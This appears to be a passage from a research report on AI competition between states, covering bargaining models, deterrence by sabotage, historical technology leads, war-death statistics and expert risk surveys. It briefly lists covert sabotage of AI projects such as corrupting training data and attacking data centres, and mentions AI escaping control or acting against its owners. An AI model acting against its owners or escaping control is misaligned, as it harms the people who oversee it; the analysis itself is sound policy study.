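
Patell and Guest accept that restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival that was certain of the coming lead and the leader's bad intentions. They are more hopeful about a rival with realistic doubts, which may question whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage, whether the United States will be the one to get it, and whether Washington would use it to destroy other countries. If the rival gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones were true, the combined risk would be 12.5 per cent, just under the example's limit of 15 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it would be almost 22 per cent. A weak signal could therefore matter much more to a rival close to its limit than to one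 far above it.

### Misjudging the lead

States can also go to war because they disagree about who would win. In the example of a prize worth 100, if both states think they are equally likely to win, each expects 35 from a war, so a deal would gain them 30 in total. If the leader instead thinks its chance is 90 per cent while the follower still thinks the chances are even, the leader expects 75 and the follower 35. No division of 100 can satisfy both, because these amounts add up to 110.

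Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge to win concessions. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare to attack.

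Governments could easily make the same mistake about AI. Even published estimates of the American lead over China range from two to eight months. A leader that wants concessions has reason to exaggerate its lead, while one that fears a preventive attack has reason to play it down. Proving a capability can also make it less useful, because a state that demonstrated a new cyberattack would help its rival find and repair the flaw.

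The harm depends on which country misjudges the lead and whether it overestimates or underestimates it. A follower that overestimates the lead may start a war over a capability that does not exist, while one that underestimates it may refuse demands it is too weak to resist. A leader that overestimates its lead may make such demands, and one that underestimates it may cut safety testing to protect a lead that is not in danger.

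Rivals may also misjudge who controls the technology. DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent, built AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human. According to a study that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. A private laboratory's success could alarm a foreign government even if the laboratory's own government had no access to the system and no plans to use it.

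### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a bid for AI dominance would alarm rivals enough to make them act, but they think this could keep the peace. If every major power expects others to sabotage such a bid, none has much reason to make one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. A state could respond to a threatening project in steps:

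- spying on the developer's staff and communications
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major powers are already in this situation, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

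They do not expect the stand-off to stay stable on its own. They want the powers to state which actions would bring which responses, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems could possibly do the inspecting and report only whether a site was complying.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack that everybody can see, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, so a rival must guess what a project might become. Under Patell and Guest's formula, a rival that would lose 15 from war and 100 from domination acts when it sees more than a 15 per cent chance of domination. If it would lose only 1 from sabotage, and sabotage works just as well, it acts at anything above 1 per cent. Sabotage could therefore be frequent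 when the saboteur loses so little by it, and much of it would hit projects that threatened nobody.

Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which helps hide many cyberattacks. But a developer that attributes a poor result to chance will not learn that its project was too threatening.

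In a later essay, Hendrycks and a co-author claimed that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust through restraint. Their criticism is fair, although their own analysis shows how hard it would be to build such trust.

Sabotage would probably do far less harm than war as long as it stayed limited, but it could occasionally lead to war. If one act of sabotage in a hundred led to a war that killed 10 million people, the average toll would be 100,000 deaths per act, even if the other 99 acts killed nobody. Forecasters would learn almost nothing about that average from a few years of sabotage that didn't lead to war.

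### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would harm itself by racing to build superintelligence. They start from two assumptions made by people who favour a race: that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both are true, they say, the race creates three dangers for a state that joins it.

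The most immediate danger is war. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence, for the reasons Fearon and Powell give. Secrecy would not help much, because such a large project would be hard to hide. Strict security could provoke an attack, because rivals that could not keep pace by stealing the technology might attack instead. Rivals might also hold back if they thought they could win the race, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

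The leader might also lose control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the conditions that would justify racing also make it more likely and more harmful. An AI can give a decisive advantage only if it improves very fast, which leaves little time to develop controls, and an AI that could defeat the world's armies would threaten its own country if it escaped. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, more than 30,000 times lower. A loss of control would also harm countries that had never joined the race.

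Finally, a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, so even a democracy that won the race could stop being democratic.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from racing. Holding back is better if q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so with these payoffs the two sides would need very little trust to avoid a race.

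That result depends almost entirely on the value of racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. Changing only that number gives:

| Value of racing alone | Trust a state needs before it holds back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| 12 | It races whatever it expects |

If the value is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races even though both would be better off if neither did. The model clarifies the disagreement over this value but cannot settle it. Someone who thinks a safe victory is likely will set the value high, and someone who expects war or loss of control will set it low.

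*The Manhattan Trap* itself describes a case in which racing looks rational. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, with results it considers equally bad. Racing then halves the risk, but these figures leave out war. If racing also brought a separate 15 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be about 24 per cent, and holding back would be safer. The case for racing would also disappear if the United States could trust China to hold back too.

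Whether the two countries could check each other is therefore crucial. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and because the inspectors would not have to be perfect. They admit that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed fewer chips. It would also be hard if ordinary AI services ran in equally large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues are much more sceptical about a voluntary halt. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and that without verification each side would carry on because it suspected the other of working in secret.

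Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only to people who want to race because they expect a sudden, decisive advantage. A government that expects AI to spread gradually and wants it for growth or ordinary military strength could accept the whole argument and still try to stay ahead.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of an AI race can help start one. In the trust dilemma, each state holds back if it expects the other to, and otherwise races. If both states believed a forecast, whether of restraint or of a race, their response would make it come true, even with no change in the technology or in their preferences.

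Official advice can also prompt a rival to respond. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman wrote that December that the idea had so far had little influence on American policy. A Chinese planner could still have taken the recommendation as a sign that an American programme was coming and argued for a Chinese one, which would have strengthened the case for the American programme.

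Other forecasts can prevent what they predict. If analysts warned of an attack on American data centres, Washington might offer reassurances or agree to inspections, and the attack might never come. The warning would then look like a false alarm, and nobody could easily show that it had worked. Washington might instead move its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of such a project could alarm a rival into attacking before the work was finished.

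Forecasters can deal with part of this problem by stating what they assume about the response. For example, they could give one probability of an attack if the United States buries its data centres and another if it accepts inspections. A government could then use the forecast to choose between the two policies. A single overall probability would have to include a guess about how the government would react to reading the forecast.

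## What do earlier technology gaps and past wars say about the size of the harm?

Large technological leads have had very different outcomes. Two empires in the Americas fell after Spain arrived with such a lead, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when it had the world's only nuclear weapons. The death tolls of wars also vary widely. Half of the interstate wars since 1823 killed fewer than about 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Forecasters can therefore find a precedent for almost any amount of harm from an AI gap, so their estimates depend heavily on which precedents they choose.

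### Three earlier leads

Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztecs had no steel, horses or guns, and two years later he held their capital. Technology was only part of the reason. He took the city with Indian allies after a three-month siege, and smallpox had struck it before the siege began, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. Figures for Aztec deaths are poor. *Cortés and the Aztecs*, on the popular site HowStuffWorks, puts them at tens or even hundreds of thousands. Over the following century, European diseases killed far more people across the Americas than the fighting did, and they would probably have spread even if the Spaniards had come only to trade.

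*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, treats these conquests as possible precedents for a takeover by AI, though it warns that they prove nothing about AI. Its third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, helps separate the effects of technology from those of disease. He seized ports around the Indian Ocean, where people had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans, and no population collapse followed. The comparison is imperfect because Portugal wanted ports rather than a land empire.

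In the nineteenth century, European states had a technological lead over most of Africa and Asia for decades. Pruet and colleagues cite Daniel Headrick's history *The Tools of Empire* on how steamships and quinine extended Europe's military reach. Steamships carried troops up rivers, and quinine protected them from malaria. Machine guns and modern rifles then made many battles very one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed 10,000 or more opponents and lost about 50 men. Weaker states could sometimes buy the same weapons, and an Ethiopian army with imported rifles defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. Much of the harm came after the fighting, from forced labour, famine and disease. Estimates of deaths in the Congo Free State, the private colony of Belgium's king, run into the millions, though historians still disagree about the number.

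The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Within a month of its first test, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, killing more than 100,000 people. It dropped none after that, even though having only a temporary monopoly gave it a motive for preventive attack. Gentile, writing about postwar American planning, found that the idea of preventive war was widespread. Leaders often advocated it in cryptic terms because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

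The United States also held back partly because it could do little with its bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter from a book on non-nuclear states that confront nuclear powers, reports that the United States had 2 warheads in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 of its bombers could carry them, and its teams could prepare only two bombs a day. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack in late 1948, no crew hit its target. Meanwhile the Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months. They did not expect atomic bombing alone to defeat the Soviet Union.

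The monopoly does seem to have made Stalin more cautious. He gave up his demand for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and dropped his claims on the Turkish Straits. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, but when the Americans found a way around the blockade, he accepted defeat rather than escalate. The chapter attributes part of this caution to the American bomb, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the risk of a nuclear response during the Berlin crisis.

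| Case | The lead | How long it lasted | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru | Steel, horses and guns, which the other side lacked | Decades | Conquest, with local allies | Two empires destroyed and an enormous loss of life, mostly from disease |
| European expansion in Africa and Asia | Steamships, quinine and modern firearms | Decades | Conquest and colonial rule | Millions of deaths in the worst cases, with no reliable total |
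| American nuclear monopoly | The only nuclear weapons, but few of them at first | Four years | Two attacks on Japan, then deterrence | More than 100,000 deaths in 1945, then no war with the Soviet Union |

In these cases, the size of the technological lead predicts the harm poorly. The atomic bomb was a much greater advance in destructive power than anything Cortés had, but the United States faced a rival that could respond by conquering Europe. The worst harm fell on societies that could not strike back. If AI followed the same pattern, a large gap would put third countries at greater risk than the leader's closest rival, but three cases are too few to establish this.

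### What contemporaries predicted

Nobody in 1519 could have predicted the greatest harm of the Spanish conquests, because nobody understood infection. Americans had far better information when they tried to predict how long their nuclear monopoly would last. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects their estimates:

| Forecaster | Date of the forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
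|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
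| CIA | September 1948 | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves expected the Soviet Union to take 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and it took less than four. In September 1948 the CIA still expected it to take nearly five more years, but the first Soviet test came 11 months later. Both forecasts were about five times too long.

People with more access to secret information tended to make worse predictions about the Soviet bomb. Groves knew that the Americans and their partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He was right that uranium and industry would be the main obstacles. But he did not expect Stalin to put the bomb ahead of almost every civilian need, and he seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own project.

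Many forecasters also didn't specify whether they were predicting a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, so people could keep saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949. Their agreement was reassuring, but they had reached the number by different and sometimes contradictory reasoning. Gordin thinks predicting the Soviet bomb was easier than forecasting AGI, since the Americans were watching one adversary and already knew how to build the technology. An error that large would matter for AI too, because a leader needs its lead to last long enough to use it.

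### How deaths are spread across wars

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson sorted the deadly conflicts of 1820 to 1945 by size. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) reports his counts as 188 conflicts with about 1,000 deaths each, 63 with about 10,000, 24 with about 100,000, 5 with about a million, and 2, the world wars, with about 10 million. On average, conflicts ten times as deadly were about a third as common. On these round numbers, the two world wars killed more than twice as many people as the other 280 conflicts combined.

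Researchers describe this pattern with a power law:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

Here X is the number of deaths in a war, m is the smallest size to which the rule applies, and a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 0.5, the chance that a war exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size. The chance of exceeding ten times that size is about a third as high, because 1/√10 is about 0.32.

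The published estimates of a are close to one half. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Fitting the curve to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths gives an exponent of 0.53, plus or minus 0.07. (The paper reports it as 1.53 because it describes the chance of an exact size rather than the chance of exceeding it.) *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Its data include civilian deaths, civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships such as Stalin's and Mao's, and give an exponent of about 0.67.

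| Source of the data | Tail exponent | Relative chance of a war 10 times deadlier | 1,000 times deadlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cederman, 1820–1997 | 0.41 | 39% | 5.9% |
| Richardson's counts, 1820–1945 | about 0.49 | 32% | 3.3% |
| Exact square root | 0.50 | 32% | 3.2% |
| Clauset, 1823–2003 | 0.53 | 30% | 2.6% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, AD 1–2015 | 0.67 | 22% | 1.0% |

The square-root rule is therefore a good approximation for wars between states, but it somewhat overestimates the chance of deadlier wars in the longer record. The choice of exponent has little effect on the estimated chance of a war ten times deadlier, but it changes the estimate for one a thousand times deadlier by a factor of six.

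Clauset shows how strange such distributions are by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. Most people would be 17 centimetres tall, about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured a few hundred people would probably conclude that giants did not exist.

Cederman explains the pattern by comparing international politics to a sandpile. Grains dropped one at a time usually cause small slides and occasionally an enormous one. In his computer model, a state that conquers its neighbour upsets the local balance of power, which can set off more conquests. The same small trigger can lead to a border war or a continental one, depending on tensions that have built up elsewhere.

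Wars can also become deadlier after they begin. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared battle deaths from year to year in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. A war was about as likely to become 10 or even 100 times deadlier in the following year as it was to become less deadly by the same factor. Equal odds still raise the expected toll, because a war that kills 10,000 people a year kills 90,000 more if deaths rise tenfold, but only 9,000 fewer if they fall tenfold. Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, while wars between states kept a persistent risk of further escalation. The evidence for that difference is thin, since only 18 of the interstate wars lasted more than a year. Still, the team's models produced wars as large as the real ones only when they included escalation, so the first months of a war over AI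 might reveal little about its final toll.

### Why the average says so little

Suppose every war kills at least 1,000 people and the square-root rule holds exactly. Then 10 per cent of wars kill more than 100,000 people and 1 per cent kill more than 10 million. The median war kills about 4,000. The average depends on the largest war that is possible. If no war can kill more than M people, the average is √(1,000 × M):

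| Largest possible war | Median toll | Average toll |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | about 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion deaths | about 4,000 | 1 million |
| 8 billion deaths | about 4,000 | 2.8 million |

The average in the last row is 28 times the average in the first, although the rows differ only in the top 1 per cent of wars. Nobody could find the right row by studying a few dozen past wars, because most of the difference comes from wars too rare to appear among them.

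The historical average is just as unstable. The Second World War alone adds about 175,000 deaths to the average of Clauset's 95 wars, which is more than 20 times the median death toll. One further war ten times as deadly as the Second World War would add about 1.7 million to the average. All four estimates of the tail exponent are below 1, where in theory the average is infinite. The average would settle down as more wars entered the record only if the exponent were above 1.

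A real war cannot kill more people than there are, so the true average must be finite. In *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, Cirillo calls war a phenomenon with "only apparently" infinite mean for this reason. He and Taleb estimate the true average by stretching the scale of deaths:

z = L − H·ln((H − y)/(H − L))

Here y is the toll, H is the world population and L is the smallest toll they include. The tolls of ordinary wars barely change, because z is almost equal to y when y is small. A toll of half the world's population becomes about 0.69H, and z grows without limit as the toll approaches the whole population. Because z has no upper limit, they can fit a standard heavy-tailed curve to it and then convert the result back to actual tolls.

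When every toll is scaled to today's population, recorded conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths average about 18 million deaths, and the corrected average is about 37 million. With other minimum sizes, the corrected average is 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded one, and without the scaling it can be up to 7.5 times. An insurer who used the recorded average would therefore charge much too little. But the correction assumes that the curve still holds for wars much larger than any on record, which no data can confirm.

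### Is the long peace luck?

If large wars have become rarer since 1945, the older record exaggerates the danger from an AI gap. Historians call the period since 1945 the "long peace". Clauset counts a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of his list. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

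Even so, he cannot rule out chance. He ran simulations in which the danger of large wars never changed, and 62 per cent of them included a 64-year stretch like the one after 1939, with five or fewer large wars. The postwar pattern would need to last about another 100 years to become statistically significant.

The 62 per cent figure is for a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. It is also reasonable to look only at the years after 1939, because nuclear weapons and the United Nations give reasons to expect a change around then. The full record has 24 large wars in 181 years, so a constant rate would produce eight or nine in any given 64 years, on average. The chance of five or fewer is then about 15 per cent. That is too high to rule out luck, but it gives much weaker support than 62 per cent to the view that nothing has changed. With so few large wars, the test could also easily miss a real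 change. Clauset accepts that the danger may have fallen, and concludes only that the change cannot have been dramatic.

Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from the longer record. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one are weak evidence that they have become rarer. Other statisticians find a break in the trend, but their dates for it differ. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists 1950 and 1965 from one study, and the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994 from others. This spread suggests that the result depends on the method and on which wars each study includes.

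Much of the dispute is about whether to count deaths or deaths as a share of the world's population. The population has grown so much that dividing by it almost always makes war appear to decline. Clauset objects that this assumes a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. On Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, while China's Three Kingdoms wars in the third century killed about 19 per cent. The ancient figure is much less reliable, though. Estimates for another early Chinese conflict, the An Lushan rebellion, range from 8 million to 36 million deaths.

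Clauset also puts the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War at 43 per cent per century. In his simplest model, each new war takes its size at random from the 95 past ones, so it has one chance in 95 of matching the Second World War. With a new war every 1.91 years, or about 52.4 a century:

1 − (94/95)^52.4 ≈ 0.43

The estimate therefore depends on a single event. A rough calculation from his fitted curve gives about 37 per cent instead. That result falls from 55 to 23 per cent as the exponent rises across its margin of error, from 0.46 to 0.60.

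The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also doubts that war is disappearing. In an article from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he says "it would be frighteningly easy" to have wars much larger than any in history. He finds that international orders, such as the Western liberal one, mostly keep the peace among their members but make war with other orders more likely. If he is right, the long peace within the West is weak evidence about a contest between the United States and China, which do not belong to the same order in his sense.

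### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate a new one. For example, someone who wants to know the chance that a war over AI would kill more than a million people could use any of these, with figures calculated from the fitted curves:

| Reference class | Chance of more than a million deaths |
|---|---|
| Wars between states since 1823, battle deaths only (Clauset) | about 4% |
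| The same wars, once they have passed 100,000 deaths | about 30% |
| Conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths, civilians included (Cirillo and Taleb) | about 9% |

All three classes are defensible. The first suits a forecaster who has no idea what kind of war it would be. The second may be better for someone who expects China and the United States to fight at full strength, because such a war would be unlikely to stop at a few thousand deaths. All three leave out the chance that a war begins.

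The rate of catastrophe among the three technological leads is even more sensitive to the choice of cases. Two of the three ended in conquest and mass death, which gives 67 per cent. A forecaster could add Britain's early lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors, which eroded without a war to preserve them, and get two out of five, or 40 per cent. Counting only leads over a rival with a large modern army would leave the nuclear monopoly and those two industrial leads, none of which was a catastrophe for the rival. But the monopoly began three weeks before Hiroshima, so someone who counts all of its victims, not just those in the rival country, would call it a catastrophe too. Britain's machinery appears on both sides of the count, since it brought no disaster to its European competitors but helped conquer much of Africa and Asia.

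Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember leaders like Cortés who won. Pánfilo de Narváez had similar weapons when he landed in Florida in 1528, but only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland with him survived. A reference class that leaves out such failures makes technology look more decisive than it was.

The list also contains fewer independent events than it appears to. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca about a decade after Cortés defeated the Aztecs, with Cortés's example to follow and the same diseases spreading ahead of him. Treating Mexico and Peru as separate confirmations would count much of the evidence twice. Historians create a related problem when they group events under one name. Cirillo and Taleb point out that the "Mongol invasions" cover many campaigns over two centuries, which can be counted as several medium-sized wars or as one of the largest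 in history.

AI may not belong to any of these classes. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, while rivals have lately matched leading AI models within months. AI may also be able to improve its own design or act against its owners, which neither steamships nor nuclear weapons could do. The leading AI states already have nuclear weapons, unlike the losing side in any of the three cases. War statistics also leave out economic subordination and dictatorship, which may do great harm without battle deaths.

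Past wars are least useful for estimating the worst outcomes. By Cirillo and Taleb's estimates, no conflict has killed more than about 19 per cent of humanity, but earlier wars could not reach everyone: a Roman war might devastate Gaul and leave Australia untouched. They argue that modern technology and connections between countries have removed that protection. The data also could not include a war that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such a war is very weak evidence about how likely one is.

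## What probabilities do experts give, and how far can they be trusted?

In a survey of 272 AI experts from late 2025, those who knew the subject gave, on average, an 18 per cent chance that AI will concentrate power in a way that causes catastrophic harm by 2030. In an earlier forecasting tournament, participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 below 0.5 per cent. The two groups were considering very different catastrophes, and neither estimated the harm from a gap between nations.

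### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous reasons between rounds. Experts can change their minds without deferring to the most senior person, and some disagreements disappear once people find they had read a question differently.

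The panel's members came from 37 countries, and most worked at universities or other research organisations. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, after seeing how others had answered and why. Of the 272 members, 214 completed all three rounds.

The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the ones they said they knew about. For each risk they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, looking five years ahead. The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

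| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
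| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The experts did this once for a future with no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once for a future in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The four risks with the highest average severity came out as follows:

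| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

Power centralization and competitive dynamics come closest to the subject of AI gaps. The first means that AI concentrates power and resources in certain "entities or groups", and the second means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. Eighty panellists claimed expertise in power centralization and 68 in competitive dynamics.

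The experts expected mitigation to help more with races than with concentrated power. One panellist thought power centralization was hard to reduce because those who build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Another thought a little coordination could make a race between companies less intense, for example through an insurer the developers jointly owned, but was less certain about races between countries. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigation efforts only briefly, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies. The fall from 17 to 7 per cent is therefore not an estimate of any particular policy's effect.

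The intervals in the table show how much the average might move with another sample of similar experts, not how far those experts disagree or how wrong they might all be. An average of 18 per cent could mean that everybody said 18, or that three-quarters of the panel said 5 per cent and the rest said 57. On severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and power centralization was among the more divisive risks.

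The percentages also can't be added up, because one catastrophe could count under several headings. The chance of a catastrophe from a race or from concentrated power would be 18 per cent if every race catastrophe were also a case of concentrated power, and about 35 per cent if the two never coincided.

### Unsure how much, or unsure whether?

The experts gave substantial probability both to catastrophe and to harm in the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the experts were more uncertain about how severe the harm would be than about whether it would occur.

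The scale made this result likely. One panellist, commenting on inequality and unemployment, pointed out that it takes very little harm to qualify as "substantial". If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year each lost a year's work, the $10 million loss would fall well within that level. Hardly anyone could doubt that AI will do that much damage somewhere in the world within five years, so only the size of the harm was uncertain.

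The study's scale for the size of harm is coarse. "Severe" physical harm runs from mass casualties to a million deaths, a range that would include most wars between states since 1823. An expert who moved ten percentage points of probability from "severe" to "catastrophic" might be thinking of a slightly worse war or of one a thousand times as deadly. The study therefore supports the view that experts do not know how large the harm would be, but it cannot show how widely their estimates of the death toll vary.

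### What the 18 per cent covers

The panellists' comments suggest that little of the 18 per cent may concern countries. One based a rating for power centralization on the American stock market, where the ten largest companies, which the panellist described as mostly AI companies, now make up 38 per cent of the S&P 500. Another worried about large developers squeezing out start-ups. A third did write about countries, fearing that concentrating AI resources in the global north would leave the global south behind. The comments on competitive dynamics also range widely, from geopolitical tension to chatbots that flatter vulnerable users to keep them talking. Nobody asked the panel how much of each risk came from gaps between nations, so these gaps could account for most of it or very little.

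"Catastrophic" covers an even wider range. It includes both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, which would be equivalent only if a life were worth $100,000. American agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

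The panellist who mentioned the designers saw this problem too. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good for almost everyone. Losses can also build up without a catastrophic event. Another panellist thought that losses from biased AI decisions would be hard to keep under $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years.

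Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that each year. This left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and a panellist asked which level to choose for them.

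### Much lower figures from a forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists argued with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of answering short-range forecasting questions. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The superforecasters gave the lower figure and the specialists the higher one.

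Much of the difference arises because that tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Under the square-root rule that roughly fits past wars, an event that kills more than 800 million people is 1/√800, or about one twenty-eighth, as likely as one that kills more than a million. An 18 per cent chance of the smaller event would then mean about a 0.6 per cent chance of the larger one. The steeper curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to 2,000 years of conflict would give about 0.2 per cent.

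The specialists' 0.35 per cent lies between these results, so the two groups of experts may not have disagreed much. The comparison is loose because the rule comes from wars, the 18 per cent covers only one of 24 risks, and much of that figure may reflect financial loss. The converted figures are 20 to 60 times the superforecasters' 0.01 per cent, and the higher threshold does not explain the gap. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Specialists also often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

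They also say that their panel's estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. Their example is a question on the site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. That question equates one death with $200 million, while the Delphi scale equates it with $100,000. Because these values differ by a factor of 2,000, agreement between the two estimates is weak support for either.

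### How good were earlier forecasts?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades comparing experts' predictions with what happened. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage.

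Estimating how soon a follower will match an AI capability looks like forecasting nuclear proliferation, because an expert can study the follower's chips, staff and budget much as a proliferation expert studies reactors and uranium. Expertise probably helps less in forecasting whether a crisis over Taiwan becomes a war, since that depends on a few people's decisions. Tetlock and his co-authors chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. AI changes fast, so even the more predictable parts of the problem may be harder to forecast than their results suggest.

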